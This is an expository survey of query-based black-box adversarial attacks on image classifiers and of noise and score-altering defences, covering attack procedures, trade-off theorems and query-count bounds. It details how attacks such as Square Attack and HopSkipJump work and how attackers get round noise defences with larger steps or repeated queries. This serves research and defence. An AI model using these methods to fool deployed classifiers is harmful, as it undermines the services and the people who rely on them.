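# Accuracy and robustness in defences against query-based black-box adversarial attacks

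## How query attacks work and how defences are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, often with a confidence score for each possible label. Companies commonly run classifiers on their own servers and sell access through an interface, so customers can send pictures and read the results but cannot look at the program. A very slight, carefully chosen change to a picture can make a neural-network classifier return a wrong label, even when a person would not notice the change. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. A query-based black-box attack finds one using only the interface, by sending many variants of a picture and reading the results.

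Defenders can add random noise to each incoming picture, alter the scores they return, retrain the classifier, or look for suspicious sequences of queries. Many of these measures reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) describes a noise defence that raised the share of pictures surviving a strong attack by almost 13 percentage points but lowered the classifier's accuracy on unattacked pictures by almost 30 points. It is hard to judge whether a defender has to accept such a trade-off without knowing what the attacker can do and what the percentages measure.

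### The attacker's limits

A classifier gives an input x one score per label, and the label with the highest score is its prediction. If the correct label is y, the attacker wins with any altered picture x′ that meets two conditions:

predicted label of x′ ≠ y, and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the distortion bound. Researchers usually measure size with either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ2 norm therefore permits a big change in a few places or a small change in many. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack has to produce a particular one. Targeted attacks take more queries, so query counts for the two types are not comparable.

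Most of the experiments use these image sets:

- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100: the same number of photographs at the same size, in 100 classes.
- ImageNet: 1.2 million training and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, usually scaled to 224 × 224 pixels.

With three colour values per pixel, a CIFAR picture has 3,072 values and an ImageNet picture has 150,528. Zimmer and colleagues set ε, the limit on ℓ2 change, to 3 for CIFAR and 21 for ImageNet. Both limits allow the same typical change per colour value, because the ℓ2 norm grows with the square root of the number of values and an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many.

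The query budget Q is the largest number of inputs the attacker may submit while attacking one image. Zimmer and colleagues set it at 20,000 for CIFAR and 40,000 for ImageNet. In practice, money and time limit it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that a commercial detector of indecent images charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 predictions, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gives the limit on Google's image service as 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate 20,000 queries take about eleven minutes, so budgets of this size are realistic unless someone is monitoring for such attacks.

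A white-box attacker has the classifier's internal weights and can calculate which way to change each pixel. A transfer attacker lacks the weights, so it trains or borrows a similar model, called a substitute, and attacks that with white-box methods. The resulting images often fool the real target too, and the attack can work without any trial queries. In that case, a defence that works by distorting the answers to queries can't disrupt it.

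Attackers can also combine query and transfer attacks by using a substitute model to guide their queries. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in a common system. The best score-based query attack and the best label-only one both used a substitute. Studies that test a defence only against query attacks without a substitute, as Zimmer and colleagues do, may somewhat overstate its robustness.

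### Estimating a gradient from scores

The *margin* of an input is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. A positive margin means the classifier is right. Inputs with a margin of zero, where the top two labels tie, make up the decision boundary. In a *score-based attack*, the attacker sees the scores, so they can calculate the margin after every query and try to push it below zero.

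One way to do this is to recover the gradient, the direction in which the margin rises fastest. A white-box attacker gets it by calculus. Over an interface, the attacker has to nudge the picture and see how the margin moves. Nudging one colour value at a time would take over 150,000 queries for a single ImageNet gradient, so attackers nudge all the values at once in m random directions u₁, u₂ and so on, and average the results. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual estimator:

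gradient ≈ (1/m) × Σ [margin(x + μuᵢ) − margin(x)] / μ × uᵢ

Here μ is a small step. Each direction is weighted by how much it raises the margin, so directions that lower the margin get negative weights. The sampling error shrinks as m grows. The attacker moves the image slightly against the estimated gradient, trims the total change to within ε, and repeats the process.

Ilyas and colleagues query each direction both forwards and backwards, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy. With N queries per estimate, a budget of Q queries allows only Q/N steps, so more queries per estimate make each step more accurate but leave fewer steps. The method also relies on measuring small differences between scores, which an interface can hide by rounding the scores coarsely.

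### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use gradients. In the ℓ∞ version, the attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting the colours in each up or down by the full ε. Each later query sets the colour shifts in one randomly placed square to +ε or −ε, and the attacker keeps the change only if it reduces the margin. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule.

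This procedure works very well on undefended classifiers. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 (about 13 steps on the usual 255-step colour scale) and a limit of 10,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, with an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. On VGG-16 the median was 1, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half the pictures. The shape of the patches strongly affects the number of queries needed. These networks process pictures through small square filters, and a square patch covers more whole filters than any other shape of the same area. Scattering the changed pixels at random instead raised the average on ResNet-50 from 73 queries to 339.

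Random search needs less information from the scores than gradient estimation does. The attacker only has to know whether the margin went up or down, so a defence misleads the search only when it reverses that comparison.

### Finding the decision boundary from labels

In a *label-only attack*, the attacker cannot measure the margin. Far from the decision boundary, every small change to the picture returns the same label, so the attacker learns nothing from it. The attacker therefore starts with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, however distorted, and works back towards the original, whereas a score-based attacker starts at the original and looks for a way out of its class.

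In HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, the untargeted version starts from the original picture mixed with enough random noise to change the label. The attacker then repeats a cycle:

1. Test the midpoint between the wrongly labelled picture and the original, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. This binary search ends at a point almost on the boundary.
2. Send a batch of small random nudges around that point. Count each as +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, multiply each nudge by its count, and average. The result points roughly straight across the boundary, to the wrong side.
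3. Step in that direction, halving the step if it lands among correct labels, and go back to the binary search.

On 100 ImageNet pictures, the median ℓ2 distortion was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. If the distortion bound were 3, the same attack on the same classifier would fail on at least half the pictures when stopped at 1,000 queries, but succeed on at least half when stopped at 5,000.

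HopSkipJump relies on a picture getting the same label every time, and one wrong answer can send the binary search into the wrong half. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) is a version that tolerates noise. It assumes that the chance of a correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two pictures. The attacker estimates the curve's centre, its steepness and the background noise as answers come in, and queries the point where the next answer should be most informative. The search stops once further queries would save fewer queries in the gradient stage than they use. The noise estimate then determines how many nudges that stage needs to be as accurate as it would be without noise. When the answers are steady, PopSkipJump uses about as many queries as HopSkipJump. When they are very noisy, it can need a million, but the adversarial examples stay about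 as good.

*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) addresses a different problem. The batches of nudges use many queries, and the adversarial example does not improve while the attacker is sending them. SurFree therefore uses no queries to estimate gradients. The original picture, a boundary point at distance d from it, and a random direction together define a plane. In that plane, the attacker tries points on the circle whose diameter joins the original to the boundary point. A point on the circle at angle θ from that diameter, measured at the original, lies at distance d × cos θ from the original, so any such point with a wrong label is closer than the boundary point. The attacker uses a binary search to find the largest angle that still gives a wrong label, then draws a new direction. If the boundary is flat, this search gives the closest adversarial point in the plane.

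On 350 ImageNet images with an ℓ2 bound of 10, SurFree succeeded on 44% within 500 queries, against 13% for HopSkipJump. At 2,000 queries the figures were 73% and 40%. By 10,000 queries, however, QEBA, which unlike SurFree estimates gradients, had reached smaller distortions. Which attack is strongest therefore depends on the query budget, so testing a defence against one attack at one budget is a fairly narrow test.

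Label-only attacks usually need more queries because the label changes only when the image crosses the decision boundary, while scores change with almost every small alteration. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with the top label alone. Newer label-only methods such as HopSkipJump and SurFree have narrowed the gap considerably, though Javeri and colleagues still describe score-based attacks as typically more efficient. A company that stops returning scores therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs but doesn't prevent it, and its honest customers lose the scores too.

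### What the percentages count

Three ratios appear in nearly every study of a defence:

clean accuracy = ordinary inputs labelled correctly ÷ ordinary inputs tested

attack success rate = attacked inputs with a wrong label found within ε and Q ÷ inputs attacked

robust accuracy = inputs still labelled correctly after the attack ÷ inputs counted

Papers use different denominators for robust accuracy. Zimmer and colleagues count only the attacked pictures, which they choose from those that the undefended classifier gets right, and take robust accuracy as 1 − attack success rate. Chen and colleagues measure it over all test pictures, so they multiply clean accuracy by (1 − attack success rate). If a classifier labels 80% of test pictures correctly and an attack succeeds on 25% of those, its robust accuracy is 75% by the first method and 60% by the second.

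The choice of pictures can also produce results that look impossible, with robust accuracy higher than clean accuracy. Some of Zimmer and colleagues' ImageNet settings show a robust accuracy of 97% beside a clean accuracy of 81%, because they measure clean accuracy on the whole test set but robust accuracy on 100 selected pictures. A sample of 100 is also small. A robust accuracy of 50% measured on 100 pictures has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

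Simon-Gabriel and colleagues have a more basic objection to robust accuracy. Noise makes a classifier mislabel some pictures even without an attack, so two noise levels start from different accuracies, and any gap in robust accuracy combines the attack's effect with the defence's own mistakes. They prefer the median distance from the original picture to the boundary, along the direction the attack found. This measure is the same for a noisy classifier as for the majority vote of its answers, and it is probably the better gauge of how well an attack searches. But a wrong label is no better for a customer when noise caused it, so robust accuracy is still the natural figure to put beside clean accuracy when weighing a defence's benefits against its drawbacks.

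This figure can only be interpreted alongside the attack, ε and Q used to measure it. Many papers also report the average or median number of queries, which can mislead because it often excludes failed attacks.

### The Pareto frontier

Most defences have a dial, such as the amount of noise, and each position of the dial gives a pair of accuracies. Here are four invented settings of a noise defence:

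| Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95% | 20% |
| Light noise | 93% | 45% |
| Medium noise | 88% | 40% |
| Heavy noise | 80% | 65% |

A row is on the Pareto frontier if no other row is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. Medium noise is not on the frontier, because light noise beats it on both. The other three rows are, because for each of them, every row with a higher clean accuracy has a lower robust accuracy. The choice among these three depends on how much harm a wrong label does and how likely an attack is. A new defence with 93% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy would remove light noise from the frontier but not heavy noise.

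A frontier can also improve by chance when a defence is tested at more settings. Zimmer and colleagues compare a noise defence at six strengths with their own version at 66 settings, which combine the same six strengths with eleven confidence thresholds for switching the noise on. Each robust accuracy has a margin of error of around ten points, so the best of the 66 will tend to score higher than the best of the six even if the thresholds have no effect.

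## Mathematical arguments about the loss of accuracy

A frontier drawn from experiments covers only the defences that somebody has tried, so it can't show whether a better defence is possible. Several groups have tried to answer this with proofs. Some of their results suggest that robustness requires some loss of accuracy and others that it doesn't, mostly because the proofs use different assumptions about the data and the attacker.

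### Two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or 1 − clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are within ε of the decision boundary, where an allowed perturbation can change the predicted label. Robust error is the sum of the two, so a defence can raise natural error and still lower robust error if boundary error falls by more.

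Their example uses points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, cut into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of zero, but every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. An attacker cannot change the output of a classifier that gives every point the same label, so its natural error and robust error are both 50%. The example is rather artificial because the attacker moves each point into a stripe where the other label is correct, and the definition of robust error still counts the classifier's correct answer there as a mistake. With photographs, researchers normally choose ε small enough that the correct label does not change.

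Boundary error includes every input that has an adversarial example within ε, even if no attacker could find it in a reasonable time. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat white-box and black-box attacks as the two ends of a scale set by the number of queries. Boundary error belongs to the unlimited end. For an attacker with a budget of Q queries, and a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, the sum has one more term:

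robust accuracy = clean accuracy − boundary error + missed share

The missed share is the fraction of inputs that are correctly labelled and have an adversarial example within ε, but for which the attacker finds none in Q queries. Because this share can be above zero, a proof that no classifier can be both accurate and robust doesn't automatically apply to query attackers. A proof that such a classifier exists does apply to them, since an input with no adversarial example within ε is safe however many queries the attacker makes.

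### Data that force a choice

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which the trade-off remains even with unlimited training data. The correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two sorts of feature:

- One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y the rest of the time.
- Each of d weak features is a random number from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

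Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature. This moves each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, and their average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack.

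Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do much better on this problem. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The number 19 comes from the inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. Without an attack, these are essentially the 5% with a misleading strong feature, so relying on that feature gives the wrong answer. Under attack, they are essentially the 95% with a correct strong feature, so relying on it gives the right answer. For each point of clean accuracy that the classifier loses by relying on the strong feature, it can therefore gain up to 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy.

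This limit also applies to query attackers, because the attacker in the proof shifts the weak features by the same amount whatever the classifier is. The result therefore holds even without any queries (Q = 0), provided the attacker knows the correct label and how the features behave.

### Data that allow both

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that photographs with different labels are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They call a set of examples *r-separated* if any two with different labels are at least 2r apart. Their classifier for such data gives each input the label of the nearest example in the set. If an attacker moves an example by less than r, it stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label doesn't change. This classifier therefore has 100% clean accuracy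 and 100% robust accuracy for any ε below r, however many queries the attacker makes.

They then measured the distances in four image sets, using the ℓ∞ norm and colour values from 0 to 1. The sets included MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a selection of ImageNet classes).

| Image set | Usual ε | Separation needed (2ε) | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture of another class |
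|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. The classes in all four datasets are clearly separated, but the features in the example by Tsipras and colleagues are not, because Gaussian distributions have infinite tails that overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

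I̶t̶ is doubtful that the measurements can support this.

A finite sample in many dimensions nearly always looks separated. If we drew 50,000 inputs at random from the example by Tsipras and colleagues, with its 10,000 weak features, any two inputs with different labels would almost certainly be at least 4 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, because at least one feature would differ by that much. An ε of only 0.06 is enough for the attack, so these data would pass the separation test by a wide margin, even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on new inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't establish perfect accuracy and robustness beyond the measured pictures, unless those pictures represent the whole distribution.

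Their distances also don't show whether robustness requires a loss of accuracy in the ℓ2 norm. The bound of 3 that Zimmer and colleagues use for CIFAR would require pictures of different classes to be at least 6 apart in that norm, but an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 guarantees only an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.212.

Another argument for optimism is based on human vision. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that people don't notice adversarial changes, so a person is already a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a network that also had to ignore these patterns would lose that advantage.

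Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the most accurate possible two-class classifier with the one that makes the fewest errors against an unlimited attacker. If the first classifier's decision boundary is smooth, the second's lies within a constant times ε of it. If the boundary has corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε. Moving the boundary a short way reduces clean accuracy only slightly, because the two labels are almost equally likely near it.

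The theorem assumes that the classifier can take any shape and that the balance between the classes shifts steadily across the boundary. The first assumption matters because Nakkiran had earlier found a problem on which no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust, and attributed this to the simplicity of linear classifiers. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, but it requires more than (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, up to a constant, where d is the number of values in an input. For CIFAR pictures and an ε of 0.031, that number has nearly 7,000 digits, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a network trained on 50,000 pictures.

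### Learning from too few examples

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) illustrates this with two separated groups of points on a plane. Any line that separates the groups is perfectly accurate, but only one line is as far as possible from both. The learner needs examples from the edges of the groups to find that line.

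Yang and colleagues saw a similar problem in networks. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.84% of its training pictures but only 83.51% of the test pictures, while an ordinary network correctly labelled 93.81% of the test pictures. The adversarially trained network had learned its training pictures but didn't generalise well to new ones.

Raghunathan and colleagues show how extra training data can make a model worse even when every answer is correct. They study linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's values. The answers contain no noise, and the model has more weights than there are examples, so many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. The training rule picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

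Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 2) and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), with answer 2. The rule gets the third weight right and sets the others to zero, giving (0, 0, 2). Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1, to stand for the altered examples in adversarial training. The rule splits the 1 equally between the first two weights, giving (½, ½, 2). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was right, is wrong by ½. If the first input value has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the average squared error on ordinary inputs rises from 1 to 2.75.

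The true weights make no errors with or without an attack, so the data here do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The loss of accuracy comes from how the training rule sets the weights in directions the examples do not cover, and it disappears once the examples cover every direction.

Raghunathan and colleagues also analyse a remedy called robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels a large stock of unlabelled inputs and the robust model trains on these as well as the original examples. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, they prove that the robust model is at least as accurate as the ordinary one and that attacks do not increase its error, as long as the attacker's changes leave the correct answer unchanged. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.3%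 to 91.8%, recovering about half of the loss relative to the 95.2% of ordinary training.

The effect of more labelled data is less clear. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 narrowed as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. Both could be right if the gap first widens and then narrows. Raghunathan and colleagues report that Min and colleagues proved this pattern for attackers with small distortion bounds.

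Robust learning may also need less data when the attacker has a limited query budget. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that if an attacker can succeed with few queries, robust learning needs few examples. But in practice, no method has closed the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than early ones did but still fall substantially short, especially on CIFAR-100.

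### The cost of noise

Zimmer and colleagues write that randomisation inevitably damages clean accuracy, citing a theorem by Tsipras and colleagues. However, that theorem is about which features a classifier relies on. Adding noise to the inputs of a trained classifier reduces accuracy more directly, and the reduction is easy to calculate when the classifier is linear.

A linear classifier with two labels computes w·x + b and returns +1 or −1 according to the sign. Its decision boundary is flat, and an input x lies at distance m = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ from it. Input randomisation adds noise z, an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ for each value of the input. For an input with the label +1, the calculation runs as follows:

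1. The score becomes w·x + b + w·z.
2. The term w·z is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is also Gaussian, with standard deviation σ‖w‖.
3. Dividing the score by ‖w‖ gives the noisy input's distance from the boundary, m + σZ, where Z is a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. The label changes if this distance is negative, which means Z < −m/σ.

probability of a changed label = Φ(−m/σ)

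Here Φ(t) is the probability that Z falls below t. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derive the matching formula for an unchanged label, Φ(m/σ).

For an input at distance 0.1, the probability of a changed label is about 2.3% when σ is 0.05 and 15.9% when σ is 0.1, so doubling the noise makes a change about seven times as likely. If all inputs lie at this distance and the classifier labels 95% of them correctly without noise, setting σ to 0.1 lowers clean accuracy to about 81%, even after counting the few wrong labels that the noise corrects.

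Real networks have curved boundaries, but the formula is still a fair guide. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, invert it to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error should be about 0.23 away. They found the noise level that produced 1% errors for each test picture in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then searched for the nearest error with a white-box attack. Most pictures fell close to the prediction, so the pictures most at risk from noise are largely the ones most at risk from an attacker. The prediction was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

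Cohen and colleagues also prove that a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input returns the label a linear classifier gives the original input. Voting would therefore restore the accuracy lost to noise but leave the decision boundary unchanged. An attacker can take the same vote by repeating each query and taking the most common label. For a linear classifier, noise therefore removes no adversarial examples and only makes single answers less reliable for both customers and attackers.

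When the decision boundary is curved, voting can move it and provide real protection. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the same label to noisy copies of an input with probability p, above one half. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This holds for any number of queries. However, the defender has to run the classifier many times per image, and stronger noise still reduces clean accuracy.

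Selective activation adds noise only when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold τ, which is meant to leave ordinary inputs unchanged. Zimmer and colleagues argue that most ordinary inputs should be above the threshold because training rewards high confidence in the correct label. At the decision boundary the top two labels tie, so neither can have a confidence above one half. An attacker searching for the boundary therefore has to send inputs that trigger the noise.

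The linear formula suggests a limit to how much accuracy a defence can preserve by adding noise only to low-confidence inputs. If confidence rises with distance from the boundary, these are the inputs whose labels the noise is most likely to change. With σ at 0.1, switching the noise off beyond a distance of 0.2 removes at most a 2.3% risk of a changed label for each input there, while an input at a distance of 0.1 still has a 15.9% risk. The defence can preserve more accuracy in a network whose confidence follows distance less closely.

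### Defences that never change a label

A defence that alters the scores after classification loses no clean accuracy if it keeps the top label the same for every input. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) contrasts such defences with those that alter the input before classification, which may change the label.

The decision boundary also stays the same, so every adversarial example still works. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, natural error and boundary error are both unchanged. Any gain in robust accuracy has to come from adversarial examples that the attack fails to find, so the defence can only slow the attacker's search.

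A defence that changes only the confidence scores doesn't slow a label-only attacker, who receives the same answers as before. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own defence. A score-based attacker who suspects that the scores are false can switch to a label-only attack. Against an informed attacker, a score-changing defence can therefore raise the number of queries only to what a label-only attack needs. That can still be a big increase, as the targeted attacks by Ilyas and colleagues showed, but customers who rely on the scores receive distorted ones.

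Slowing a search can be worthwhile in principle. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) proves that, for certain classifiers, attackers with limited computing power are much less likely to find small adversarial changes than unlimited attackers are. Like cryptography, the proof depends on problems that are hard to compute, and altering a classifier's scores doesn't create such a problem. Slowing the search also doesn't help when the attacker doesn't need to search. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker never sends a query, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy would have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, whatever scores it returned.

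## Mathematical arguments about the number of queries needed

A defence that removes no adversarial examples can still help if the attacker runs out of queries before finding one. How much it helps depends on how many queries a search takes and how fast that number grows as the defender makes the answers less reliable. Most of the relevant theorems concern particular attacks, and the few that cover every possible attacker apply only to problems much simpler than classifying photographs.

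### The price of a gradient

Estimating a gradient by nudging one colour value at a time is called the method of finite differences. With a small step μ, it gives:

slope along value i ≈ [margin(x + μeᵢ) − margin(x)] / μ

Here eᵢ is 1 at colour value i and 0 everywhere else. Estimating the gradient this way takes d + 1 queries for an input with d values, or 3,073 for a CIFAR image. Stepping both ways along each value is usually more accurate but takes 2d queries. The attacker needs a new gradient after every move, so at d + 1 queries per move, ten moves on an ImageNet image would take about 1.5 million queries.

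An attacker can also estimate the gradient from random directions, using as few of them as they like. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) shows that an accurate estimate needs a number of random directions at least proportional to d, and in the paper's tests random directions needed more queries than finite differences did. An estimate from one direction takes few queries, but it is so rough that the attacker has to make moves about d times smaller, and therefore about d times as many of them.

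In practice, attackers need far fewer queries than this. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) reported that attacks using random directions needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier methods. The theoretical figure is the number of queries needed to estimate the gradient accurately, but an attacker can stop as soon as the margin falls below zero, and a rough direction is often enough for that.

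### The defender's noise and the attacker's step

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every incoming picture. An attacker who wants to compare x with x + μu, where u is a random direction, really gets the scores of x + νv₂ and x + μu + νv₁, where v₁ and v₂ are independent noise. If the margin is linear with gradient g, the two scores differ by:

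μ(g·u) + ν(g·(v₁ − v₂))

The attacker wants to know the first term, which has a typical size of μ‖g‖ when u is also Gaussian. The second term is noise with a typical size of √2 × ν‖g‖. Both terms scale with the steepness ‖g‖, so the reliability of the comparison depends only on the ratio ν/μ. The noise reverses the sign of the difference in a fraction arctan(√2 × ν/μ)/π of comparisons.

A reversed sign misleads a random search. For gradient estimation, Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of queries that grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)² × d³. The table shows both effects.

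| ν/μ | Comparisons with the wrong sign, linear margin | Upper bound on queries, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 30% | 5.8 times |
| 10 | 48% | 229 times |

An upper bound of this kind shows that a particular attack will reach its goal within a certain number of queries, but the attack may need fewer. Only a lower bound on the number of queries that any successful attack needs would guarantee protection. For a CIFAR picture, d³ alone is about 29 billion, yet Qin and colleagues measured an average of 466 queries for successful gradient attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The bound is also for reaching a point where the smoothed margin is flat, which may not be an adversarial example.

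Their theorem on random search has the same weakness. It gives an upper bound on the probability of a wrong comparison. With their approximation for small steps, this bound is about 2ν/μ, so it reaches 100% and becomes uninformative once ν is half of μ. The case for the defence therefore rests on the simpler linear calculation and on experiments, in which attacks generally failed more often as ν/μ rose.

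### Taking larger steps

An attacker who knows about the noise can increase μ to lower the ratio. Qin and colleagues found that with ν and μ both at 0.01, the random-direction attack NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. They criticise earlier work for overlooking this adjustment and so overestimating how well a little noise protects a model.

Larger steps have a cost of their own, because the margin curves. The slope between two distant points can be quite different from the slope at the starting point. Berahas and colleagues give a bound that covers both problems. If every score is wrong by at most b, and the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error in each slope from forward finite differences is at most:

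Lμ/2 + 2b/μ

The first part comes from curvature and grows with the step, while the second comes from the wrong scores and shrinks as the step grows. The sum is smallest at μ = 2√(b/L), where it equals 2√(Lb). With L = 1 and b = 0.0001, for example, the best step is 0.02 and the error can still be 0.02. If the defender makes b 100 times as large, the best step and the remaining error both become ten times as large, so a larger step recovers only some of the lost accuracy.

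The tests by Qin and colleagues show the same limit. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. In Square Attack, the step is the size of the square, and raising that setting from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled the average number of queries.

The defender can't raise ν indefinitely either, because a larger ν changes more labels on ordinary pictures. Noise protects best if ν can be well above the largest step that is still useful to the attacker, yet small enough to change few labels for customers. Whether such a value exists depends on the network, and the theorems don't establish whether it does.

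### Repeating each query

The attacker can also send the same picture several times and average the scores. Suppose two candidate pictures differ by 0.01 in true loss, the quantity the attacker wants to lower (such as the margin), and each score has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

1. The difference between two single answers has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071.
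2. The attacker picks the better candidate if this difference has the right sign, which happens with probability Φ(0.01/0.071), or about 56%.
3. Averaging n answers for each candidate divides the standard deviation by √n, so the probability rises to Φ(0.141 × √n).

| Repeats of each candidate | Queries per comparison | Comparisons that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56% |
| 25 | 50 | 76% |
| 100 | 200 | 92% |
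| 271 | 542 | 99% |

The number of repeats needed for a given reliability grows with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries needed for each comparison. Because this number is always finite, independent noise doesn't make an attack impossible, but the extra queries may still stop an attacker who has a fixed number available. An attacker with 10,000 queries can make 5,000 comparisons if each is made once, but only 50 if each is repeated 100 times.

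An attacker may do better without repeating queries. Suppose each change the attacker tries is equally likely to raise or lower the loss by 0.01, and they keep the changes that seem to lower it. On average, 5,000 single comparisons lower the loss by about 2.8, while 50 comparisons made more reliable by repetition lower it by only about 0.2. Many unreliable moves work better here than a few reliable ones because later moves can make up for mistakes. Repetition helps more in attacks that tolerate mistakes poorly, such as HopSkipJump.

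The defence that Qin and colleagues analyse adds noise to the picture, not directly to the score. The average over repeated queries therefore approaches the mean score of noisy copies of the picture, which can differ from the score of the picture itself. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that this makes the defence hard to evade. One of their examples is a function that sums the squares of the input's values. For an all-zero input of ImageNet size, the true output is 0, but with noise of 0.01 per value the average output is about 15.

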